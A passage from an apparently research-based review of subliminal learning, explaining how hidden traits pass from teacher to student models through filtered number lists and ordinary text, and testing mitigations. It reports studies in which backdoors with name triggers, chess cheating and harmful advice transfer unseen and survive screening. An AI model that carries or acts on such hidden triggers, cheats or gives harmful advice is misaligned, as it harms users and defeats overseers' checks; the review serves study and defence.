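The 67.7% is an average over six runs that varied widely (95% confidence interval 49% to 86%), but the difference from the other sizes is too large to be due to chance.

Traits can sometimes pass to a student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's. In *phantom transfer*, a related method, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and its preference can reach such a student even after filters remove every answer that seems to reveal it. According to Feng and colleagues, later work traced this to faint hints that survive the filters, which people and language models can often find by reading the text. If so, the student is learning from the meaning of the text in the ordinary way. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different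 models through numbers alone.

### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved that, in a simplified case, a student trained on a teacher's outputs cannot move away from the teacher. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers some loss L, such as one that is high when the model does not prefer owls. The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The student's step never points against the teacher's, and unless the two steps are exactly perpendicular, it also lowers L, even though the student never trained on L.

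In the proof, let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on the student's training inputs with respect to each weight.

1. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ.
2. If the student minimises the squared difference, gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by δ = ηJᵀJΔ.
3. The overlap between the two steps is Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative.
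4. The teacher's step was Δ = −ε∇L, where ε is its learning rate, so the student's step changes L by about ∇L · δ = −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖².

With KL divergence as the student's loss, another matrix appears between Jᵀ and J, but it can't make the overlap negative either.

Suppose the teacher's step changed two weights by 3 and 4, in some tiny unit, and the number lists depend only on the first weight. With η = 0.1, the student's step is (0.3, 0). Its overlap with the teacher's step is 0.9, and the student's preference for owls rises a little because the first weight contributed to that preference.

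Small image classifiers show the effect clearly. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to match three extra outputs of the teacher that have no assigned meaning. Cloud and colleagues found that the student then recognises more than half of the digits in a test set. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) train the student on pure noise images in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and explain the result with the same algebra. The extra outputs and the digit outputs are computed from the same hidden layers, so when the student adjusts those layers to match the teacher's extra outputs, its digit outputs also move towards the teacher's. More extra outputs transfer more of the teacher's change to the student.

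The theorem guarantees the direction of the change but not its size. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student was trained to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. A narrow, simple network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while two convolutional networks (the usual design for images) picked up almost none. In their experiments with extra outputs, the student's performance rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point. The proof assumes that outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights, which stops being accurate when the weights move far.

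### Where the theorem does not apply

Most experiments with language models violate the theorem's assumptions. A prompt or steering vector doesn't change the teacher's weights, so Δ is zero and the student's step has no weight change to follow. The teacher's outputs still differ from the student's, but there may be no small weight change that would produce that difference. Step 4 also fails, because the teacher never took a gradient step on L.

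The student's training usually violates the assumptions too. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, and the optimiser Adam rescales the step for each weight. Both put an extra matrix in front of JᵀJΔ, so the overlap with Δ can be negative. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for LoRA students trained with Adam, the language models in which researchers have found subliminal learning most easily.

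### The teacher and student vectors

Blank and colleagues propose that a system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector and that the student learns this vector. They test this by computing two vectors. Let x be a request to continue a list of numbers, h the original model's residual stream at one layer, and h′ the trained student's.

v_teacher = average of h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)

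v_student = average of h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)

The teacher vector is the change in a model's activations caused by the trait prompt, with the weights fixed. The student vector is the change caused by training, with the prompt fixed. In the basic definition, both are measured at the marker that opens the model's answer.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4b with rank-8 LoRA, Adam and 10,000 number lists. To rule out simple explanations, the experimenters had a language model search the lists for anything associated with the trait, such as the number 9 for a cat's nine lives. The cosine similarity between the student's shift and the teacher vector rose steadily during training, but stayed near 0.1 in a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

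All these vectors come from number lists, so they resemble each other even when the animals differ. When Blank and colleagues subtracted the part that all traits shared, each student vector still closely matched its own teacher vector, while its similarity to the others was usually near zero.

### Adding and removing the vectors

Similar directions don't prove that the vector causes the preference, so Blank and colleagues also added and removed it. They ran four tests, first with the prompted teacher and then with a teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers about loving cats.

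| Test | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher vector to the original model while it writes the numbers | The student acquires the trait | 50% of the effect |
| Remove the teacher vector from the altered teacher while it writes | Nearly all of the effect disappears | The effect disappears |
| Add the student vector to the original model | The trait appears | 58% of the effect |
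| Remove the student vector from the trained student | More than half of the effect disappears | More than 80% disappears |

For the last test, they replaced the student's activation along the vector with the original model's value, which undoes only what training changed in that direction. Setting the activation to zero instead could have disrupted the model.

The tests are strong evidence that the vectors matter, but weaker evidence that a single vector explains the whole effect. Up to half of the preference survived the last test in the main setting, and Blank and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each test. With Qwen, for example, they added the teacher vector at layer 23, but for the removal test they took a vector from layer 20 and removed it at every layer.

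### Which traits transfer

If the student learns a vector, a trait should transfer only when its vector can produce the trait. Blank and colleagues checked this with 16 animals. For each, they measured how often the original Qwen model named the animal when steered with that animal's teacher vector, and how often a student named it after training on numbers. The correlation between the two rates was 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering never produced the preference, and no student acquired it. The peacock vector steered the model well, but the student acquired the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

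Before training any student, a developer could therefore estimate which preferences are likely to spread. But the correlation comes from only 16 animals, and it might partly reflect how readily the model names each animal under any influence.

According to the account, traits other than preferences also passed from teacher to student. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a pirate prompt introduced itself as a pirate captain. Another, whose teacher loved haiku, answered a question about rivers with a haiku.

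Blank and colleagues then replaced the prompt with vectors, some derived from pairs of prompts for happiness, Shakespearean language or concise answers, and others random. By training step 1,000, the cosine similarity between the student's shift and the teacher's vector exceeded 0.5 for all of them, including the random ones. Students also became better at predicting text from their steered teachers. But the students' behaviour changed recognisably only when the vector had a clear meaning. A student can therefore absorb a change that no behavioural test would detect, because nobody knows what to test for.

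### How numbers carry a vector

A steering vector for cats makes a model more likely to mention cats. It also slightly changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens, such as digits, in ways that depend on arbitrary details of that model's weights rather than on what the vector means. A filter that removes every mention of cats leaves these changes in place.

Blank and colleagues measured this trace directly. The original model's average loss on the teacher's numbers was 0.727 nats per token. The cat prompt lowered it to 0.586, making the numbers about 15% more probable per token. Adding the teacher vector at a single position in the input lowered the loss to 0.682, about a third of the prompt's effect. A vector from OLMo-3-7B made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, which explains why transfer between different models usually fails.

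To reproduce the numbers, the student has to shift its activations. The theorem's algebra still applies if the vector v replaces the weight change Δ. If adding v changes the outputs by Jv, where J now describes the response to activations, gradient descent on the squared difference would move the activations by ηJᵀJv. The overlap of this step with v is η‖Jv‖², which again cannot be negative. This argument holds only for small vectors and ignores how a change in weights changes the activations, but it suggests why the gradient should move them towards v.

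Blank and colleagues compared the gradients on the cat-loving teacher's numbers with those on ordinary numbers and found a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. Most of each gradient points in other directions, so this component has to build up over many steps.

### Adam and plain gradient descent

Whether it builds up may depend on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so all weights change by roughly similar amounts.

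Suppose one weight's gradient alternates between +100 and −100, another's stays at 0.1, and training becomes unstable if any weight moves by more than 0.001 in a step. Plain gradient descent needs a learning rate of 0.00001 to keep the first weight within this limit, so the second moves only 0.001 in 1,000 steps. Adam could move the second weight by about 1 in the same number of steps, while the first weight's steps mostly cancel out.

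Blank and colleagues found that a small share of the LoRA weights in their students had very large gradients and dominated plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent failed to transfer the preference, even when its final training loss matched Adam's. When they froze the large-gradient weights and gave all the others the same step scale, the preference transferred without Adam.

According to Feng and colleagues, two other groups transferred preferences with plain gradient descent, although Blank and colleagues could not reproduce one of these results. Feng and colleagues offer a likely explanation, based on LoRA students they trained for 4,500 steps with plain gradient descent and a much larger learning rate. The preference transferred from 100,000 different number lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. With Adam, it transferred from the repeated lists as well. Adam is therefore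 not necessary, but it lets the student acquire the preference from less varied data.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Researchers also disagree about the role of LoRA. Blank and colleagues found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in three models, although students of steered teachers still learned the vector weakly. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning. In their LoRA experiments, transfer was strongest at a middle rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

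But Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need higher ones. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred preferences most strongly. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. These results use the learning rates that produced the most transfer, so a developer who chose the rate for another reason might see less.

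Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists, while a student with fewer adjustable weights or more examples has to find a simple change that explains them all, such as loving cats. In support of this, a penalty that kept the weight changes small also made high-rank students acquire the preference. This is surprising because such penalties normally limit what fine-tuning changes, but here the penalty increased an unintended change.

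Other evidence contradicts the claim that LoRA is essential. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes models that can also produce images. Students trained on number lists showed their teachers' traits in images at LoRA ranks of 64 and 256, and fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats still drew cats more often than the original model did.

Nief and colleagues also found that the preference often appears only when the student's prompt resembles the one it had during training, and this finding has held up better. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. At LoRA rank 8, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt and in 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. In students trained with the default prompt, applying the LoRA weights only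 at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. A developer who tests a student with a different system prompt could therefore miss a preference that users would see.

### Do prompted teachers also pass on a vector?

Hadley and Gultepe question the central claim of Blank and colleagues. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on numbers from two kinds of teacher, one with a system prompt and one with a steering vector. Both kinds of teacher passed on their preferences. The steered teacher's student reproduced the vector at the layer where the researchers had added it, but the prompted teacher's student showed no such match at any layer.

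The choice of vector may explain part of this disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe computed theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured how the prompt about loving cats shifts the activations on number requests. A prompted student could match the second vector without matching the first.

Another experiment by Hadley and Gultepe avoids this problem. They froze the model and trained only a steering vector on the number lists, without specifying its direction. This worked better than LoRA on the steered teacher's numbers. It reliably failed on the prompted teacher's numbers, though LoRA transferred the preference from the same data. They tried only one layer in each model, and a prompt affects every layer, so a vector at another layer or several vectors together might have succeeded. So far, the evidence that a student learns its teacher's vector is strong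 for steered teachers but seems to depend on the model and the method for prompted ones.

Steering is an effective way to pass on a preference. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt trained a steering vector to make the teacher produce a chosen answer. Across four models, steering transferred biases more strongly than the usual prompt did.

Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between animals and numbers depends on meaning by adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened a link based on meaning, such as cats having nine lives. This supports the view that numbers carry preferences through accidental features of the weights that teacher and student share. They tried only one form of noise, on about eight animals, so the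 size of the increase is uncertain.

### Token entanglement and divergence tokens

Zur and colleagues earlier proposed that the link arises in the final layer, through what they call *token entanglement*. A model's last vector has a few thousand numbers, but the vocabulary has many more tokens, so the model cannot adjust every token's logit independently. Raising the logit of "owl" might also raise that of "087". A teacher that loves owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would also become more likely to say "owl".

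Entanglement can explain only part of the effect. Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the preference still transferred. Blank and colleagues add that the student never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, so it has not simply become more likely to say the word. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement contributes when the trait is a favourite digit and the student trains on number lists, but is not the main cause. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that some models, such as Qwen, split a number into several tokens, which can distort measurements of the link between a number and an animal.

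Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, after "41" a cat-loving teacher might continue with 2, while teachers that love other animals continue with 7. Nief and colleagues report that leaving these positions out of training eliminates the transfer. This locates the signal in the text but doesn't explain why learning to write 2 should make a model love cats. It is therefore compatible with the steering account, since a vector would most easily change the chosen token where two tokens were almost equally likely.

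### Trait-direction drift

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, concentrate on how the signal builds up during training. They measure how strongly an answer r to a request x bears the mark of the biased prompt:

G = ln P(r | biased prompt, x) − average of ln P(r | neutral prompt, x)

The average is over several neutral prompts. If the biased teacher writes the answers, the expected value of G is the average KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the neutral ones, so it cannot be negative. Single answers can have a negative G, but on average the training data favour the biased prompt. Each training step moves the student slightly along a trait direction, with some noise. The student drifts towards the trait if the accumulated signal exceeds the noise.

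Their theorem adds little to the previous sentence, so the account depends on the experiments. For single answers, G correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step moved the student along the trait direction. Liu and colleagues then sorted the answers into ten groups by G and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average G correlated strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with its student's drift, which they take as evidence of accumulation. But averaging over a group removes much of the noise in single answers, which would raise the correlation by itself, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

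The link between G and behaviour was also uneven. When the data was divided into six groups by G, Qwen students trained on high-G answers developed a clearly stronger owl preference than those trained on low-G answers. Among Llama students, only those trained on the group with the highest G stood out.

In both this account and that of Blank and colleagues, a weak, consistent signal moves the student in one direction over many steps. The main difference is that Liu and colleagues define this direction through the probabilities a model gives to answers under different prompts, while Blank and colleagues define it in the residual stream. Liu and colleagues' definition does not require a single vector at one layer to reproduce the trait, so Hadley and Gultepe's results are less of a problem for it.

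### Capabilities and backdoors

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a short prompt can produce. In October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues showed in *Beyond Owls* that more complex traits can also transfer.

In one experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, an arbitrary function that could not have appeared in pretraining data. The teacher then continued word lists and answered ordinary instructions. Filters removed all digits from this text, along with any words that appeared in the task's prompt. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the filtered text explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. The student had therefore learned something about the function's shape.

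In another experiment, a teacher model trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. Nemotron, a model from another family, did not improve when trained on the same kind of data.

Another experiment tested a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The teacher answered in French when a request included a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of requests with female names and for none of the others. The rule also worked for names that the teacher had not seen in training. In a fourth experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Students trained only on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

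A single vector may be too simple to encode a skill, so these results test the steering account in a new way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on labelled examples of the first two tasks and compared it with the best students, which were trained only on unrelated text.

| Test | Steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Random function, inputs like those in the teacher's training (variation explained) | 39% | 38% |
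| Random function, inputs between those values (variation explained) | 11% | 29% |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 (correct) | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 (correct) | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The students generalised better in both tasks, so they had probably learned more than a single vector can express. The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers added the vector at only one layer and one position. The backdoor and cheating results challenge the steering account less, because the chess teacher and the teacher in a second backdoor experiment were themselves steered models. A fixed vector can also produce conditional behaviour, since its effect depends on the context.

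All four transfers were incomplete and sensitive to the setup. Several worked better when the developer restricted LoRA to the attention layers, which is unusual in practice. The training target mattered even more for the random function. When the student trained on the teacher's sampled words instead of its probabilities, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function. The backdoor did transfer through sampled numbers, but the student needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the lists came from a different teacher.

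Altered self-teachers usually supply full probabilities and share the student's starting weights, and both favour transfer. However, in most of these experiments the teacher also wrote the text, and Feng and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether their findings apply to on-policy self-distillation.

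## How much unintended change spreads, and what reduces it

In 2026, researchers measured unintended changes in altered copies and in the students of misaligned teachers, and tested several ways to reduce these changes.

### Side effects of steering

Steering one behaviour usually changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested this with 67 behaviours, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, about 50 per model. The steered models answered 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and a separate model graded every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

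Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so the average vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. Most of these changes were small. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points between the lowest and highest usable strengths, although the largest exceeded one point in Gemma-3-4B. Random vectors changed the grades by about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the side effects.

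About 64% of the variation followed one pattern. Vectors that made a model take more initiative also tended to make it explain more and write less concisely, and other vectors had the opposite effects. This pattern may matter for ACSD, whose vector partly encodes brevity, because Lu and colleagues tested their students only on accuracy.

Two behaviours can also affect each other in opposite directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between two vectors, which developers often use to check for side effects, cannot predict this difference because it is the same whichever behaviour the developer steers. Such measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a vector's low similarity to the refusal vector was no evidence that steering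 with it would leave refusal unchanged.

Ong and colleagues instead forecast side effects from ordinary, unsteered text. They fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and a vector r that recognises a given behaviour at the later layer. For a steering vector v, the forecast is

⟨Wv, r⟩

A positive value means that steering should strengthen the behaviour. Among the strongest tenth of the forecasts, the sign was right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method predicted the size of an effect less well. Before distilling a steered copy, a developer can learn more by running it on test questions, but forecasts could help narrow down a long list of candidate vectors.

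### Steered and prompted teachers

A prompt may cause less unintended change than a steering vector does. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making a model express a given concept, including prompts and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. It averaged eleven measures of side effects, such as losses in fluency, knowledge and resistance to harmful requests. No method of steering activations made the models express the concepts more strongly than a prompt did without also causing more side effects.

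The table shows results for 50 concepts on the smaller model. All three measures use a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Learned steering at every layer (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

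The difference-of-means vector, the kind that SafeSteer and ACSD use, did worst. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to four other languages, the steered output still expressed the concepts about as strongly, but the loss of fluency rose to 0.58 and the loss of relevance to 0.61. A developer who checks a steered copy only in English could miss most of the damage.

The comparison does not settle which kind of teacher is better. Prompts could not produce the strongest effects, and a student may need a strong teacher because training moves it only part of the way toward the teacher. ACSD's students improved even though their steered teachers wrote poor answers. Yang and colleagues did not train any students on their steered models.

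A developer can also try to repair the steered copy. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered Gemma-3-4B to accept correction more willingly, and the steered model gave harmful answers to 42.5% of harmful requests. The study then replaced the feed-forward block at the steered layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time, and trained this block to keep the original model's answers to harmful requests even under steering. With a new vector fitted to the repaired model, the rate fell to 14.4%, and the model was about as willing to accept correction as before the repair. However, the developer must decide in advance which behaviours to protect, and the new block could introduce small changes of its own that a student could copy.

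### A teacher that gives harmful advice

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what reaches the student. The researchers made each teacher narrowly harmful by fine-tuning it on 4,100 harmful answers to one kind of request in one subject, such as medical advice or summaries of texts about sport. In one training example, a user who feels well on an antidepressant asks about stopping it, and the answer is to simply stop taking the pills.

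The student started as the original model and trained on 240 harmless prompts about 29 subjects. Askin and colleagues compared three training methods:

- *Imitating samples*: the teacher writes answers, and the student learns to produce the same words.
- *Full probabilities*: the student trains on the same answers but matches the teacher's whole distribution at every position, under forward KL.
- *On-policy*: the student writes the answers, and the teacher supplies only the probability of each token that the student wrote.

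For the two methods that use the teacher's text, another model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it was safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 60 on either. This screening was stricter than the final tests, which counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B students, averaged over four teachers. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and the original model did so 6.7% of the time.

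| Training method | Trained on the 240 prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating samples | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

Averages over all twelve teachers and twelve kinds of test question were lower but showed a similar pattern. The teachers scored 52.1%, while students trained on samples scored 29.8%, those trained on-policy 41.2%, and those trained with full probabilities 39.9%. On-policy training usually causes less forgetting, but it gave no protection here. With full probabilities, one pass through the prompts produced more than 90% of the misalignment measured after three.

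The students' behaviour depended more on the kind of request than on the subject. A student whose teacher had learned to give harmful medical advice was also likely to give harmful financial advice, but less likely to write misleading summaries. Developers who suspect a problem with one kind of request should therefore first test that kind of request in other subjects.

### Why screening the text did not help

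Removing harmful text does not remove the teacher's preference for it. Suppose the student writes "Before you stop taking it, talk to your doctor", giving "doctor" a probability of 0.6 where the harmful teacher gives it 0.1. The on-policy loss for that token is

ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 1.8

and training will usually make "doctor" less likely. A grader would approve the sentence, since the advice is good, but the student learns from it to give that advice less often.

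Askin and colleagues confirmed that screening does not prevent misalignment in this setting. They graded the student's own answers during on-policy training and removed the 15% to 20% that failed. After three passes, students from three model families gave misaligned answers 39.6%, 37.6% and 33.8% of the time, compared with 39.3%, 36.8% and 34.4% without screening.

The results with everyday prompts are only partly a case of hidden transfer, because the student matches the harmful teacher's probabilities, and on requests for advice these already favour harmful advice, even if the text does not. Mathematics problems are a better test because their solutions leave little room for harmful advice. Students trained on them still became roughly four times as likely as the original model to give misaligned answers.

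In another experiment, the researchers used 2,000 mathematics problems and the full-probability method. Students trained on the teacher's solutions gave misaligned answers 28.0% of the time. Students trained on the data set's reference solutions, which the teacher had not written, still did so 21.8% of the time.

### Swapping the teacher and the text

In distillation, the text can come from one model and the probabilities from another. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B on harmful medical tutoring and another on misleading summaries of texts about sport. Both copies answered the 240 prompts, and the researchers then trained students with every combination of teacher and text. The last four columns show the percentage of misaligned answers to four kinds of test question.

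| Teacher | Writer of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

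Changing the writer moved the results by at most five points, while changing the teacher moved some of them by more than 50 points. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the kind of misalignment, and the data determine how much of it reaches the student.

The swap supports the first half of this conclusion well, at least when the prompts stay the same. The evidence for the second half comes mainly from mathematics, where much less transferred even though the students trained on six times as many answers. But the mathematics figures average over different kinds of test question, so they do not show whether new prompts also change the kind of misalignment.

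When the teacher is an altered copy of the model, this suggests training only on prompts needed for the intended change. A narrow set of prompts would reduce unintended changes but not eliminate them. It could also weaken the intended change on requests that the prompts don't cover.

### Repair by an aligned teacher

The same method can also reverse misalignment. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned Llama students to match the original model's full probabilities on the 240 prompts, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4%. When the training text was instead 800 of the harmful answers that had misaligned the students, the rate still fell to 3.3%, because the original model gives those answers low probability.

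Repair was more complete than the damage, since no student had become as misaligned as its teacher. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training made them easier to realign. As with unlearning, the harmful behaviour might still be in the weights, and a relearning test would measure how easily it returns.

A developer who uses an altered self-teacher always has the original, aligned model available and can repair unintended changes by training the student back towards it. Doing this on every kind of request would also erase the intended change, so the developer would have to restrict the repair to requests that the change should not affect, as the watermark study did with its ordinary questions.

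### From fine-tuned teachers to altered copies

Askin and colleagues altered their teachers only by changing the weights, so their percentages may not apply to teachers altered at run time with a prompt, a steering vector, flattened attention or edited logits.

These teachers differed from the original model by a rank-32 LoRA update, and the students trained LoRA matrices of the same rank from the same starting point, so some setting of the student's weights would have reproduced the teacher exactly. A prompt or a vector may have no exact equivalent in the weights, so a student might learn less from a teacher altered that way, or learn something different. The argument about screening still applies, because it depends only on the loss and not on how the developer altered the teacher.

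The evidence is mixed on whether students pick up harmful behavior from a teacher made harmful by a prompt. Liu and colleagues, who explain subliminal learning as drift along a trait direction, gave a teacher a malicious system prompt and trained students on its number lists. The students gave malicious answers 29.55% of the time. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues could not reliably pass on misalignment in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). Both groups trained students on sampled text, the weakest of the three methods Askin and colleagues compared. Repeating that comparison with prompted and steered teachers would be the most useful follow-up.

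Prompted teachers can also pass on traits that nobody put in the prompt. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told teachers to prefer one of 30 colours, animals or cities, and trained students on unrelated output such as numbers. They then measured how much each of the 30 possible answers had gained:

gain = average of ln(probability after training / probability before)

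In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer. The other answer was usually a related one. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". Because the measure is relative, an answer can gain a lot and still be rare, but the pattern persisted when Zhao and Zhong used the final probabilities instead.

A test for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss most of the change. To predict which answers would gain, Zhao and Zhong added the prompt's average effect on the activations to the original model and asked it the same questions. The predictions were partly accurate, with correlations to the students' actual gains ranging from 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings.

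### Countermeasures for a known trait

To suppress hidden transfer of a known unwanted trait, a developer can leave divergence tokens out of the loss. These are the tokens where teachers with different traits disagree. Schrodi and colleagues identified them and introduced this method. Finding them requires running the text through teachers with other traits. The method suits number lists, where the trait has nothing to do with the task. But when an altered copy scores text about the intended change, the tokens where it disagrees with other models also contain what the student is supposed to learn, so leaving them out would remove that too.

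*Inoculation prompting* puts a description of the unwanted trait into the student's prompt during training and removes it afterwards. With the prompt, the student already shows the trait, so the weights need to change less to fit the training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way on insecure code rarely showed the broader misbehaviour that such training can cause. But the models had still learned the misbehaviour and showed it with certain prompts. The system prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

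A developer training a model toward an altered copy of itself could reduce unintended change by prompting the student to show the unwanted trait during training. Suppose the teacher's prompt asks for short answers but also makes them rude. If the developer told the student to be rude during training, teacher and student would differ mainly in length, so the student would mainly learn to give shorter answers. The developer must notice the rudeness first, and the student might become rude again if a later prompt resembled the one used in training.

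A developer can do the same with a vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *preventative training*, in which the developer adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait to the student's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector supplies the shift that the data would otherwise produce, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. Given Ong and colleagues' results, the vector probably supplies some unrelated shifts too. Training could change the weights to compensate for these, and those changes would remain after the developer removed the vector.

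Liu and colleagues limit drift during training instead. They first choose a bank of test answers whose log-probabilities distinguish a model with the trait from one without it. During training, they combine the changes in these log-probabilities into one number, c, and add a penalty when c leaves a permitted range from a to b:

λ · [ max(0, c − b)² + max(0, a − c)² ]

With a range from −0.5 to 0.5, a drift of 0.3 adds no penalty and a drift of 0.9 adds 0.16λ. The penalty lowered the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. It covers only what the test answers measure. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier method suppressed misbehaviour by blocking chosen internal features, but the misbehaviour later returned, apparently by another route. Glass and colleagues similarly found that refusal came back even though their edit was still in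 the weights.

### Staying close to the original model

*Liminal training*, by Yanagisawa and colleagues, does not require the developer to know the trait. It adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = cross-entropy on the teacher's text + λ · KL(original ‖ student)

The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. With LoRA, the developer gets the original model's predictions by switching off the added matrices, so each step needs one more pass through the model and memory for a second set of logits.

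Yanagisawa and colleagues tested liminal training on five models, using teachers that favored a particular animal. When students trained on number lists, ordinary training raised their probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. When they trained on written solutions to school mathematics problems, the increases were 3.3 and 0.9 points. Average gains in mathematics were similar, at 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training, although Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less with liminal training. Rewording the prompts or freezing some layers gave less consistent protection.

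These probabilities are averages over the whole training run. Averaging favours a method that acts mostly at the start, because a student that acquired the preference late would still have a low average.

In another test, a teacher solved the mathematics problems in French, and the researchers then questioned the student in English:

| Training | Answers in French (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|
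| None | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| Liminal | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |
| Constant penalty | 4.3 | 38.2 |

A penalty therefore worked much better in the first pass than in the last. Yanagisawa and colleagues do not know why. The type of penalty probably matters too, since Feng and colleagues found that keeping the weight changes small could increase hidden transfer.

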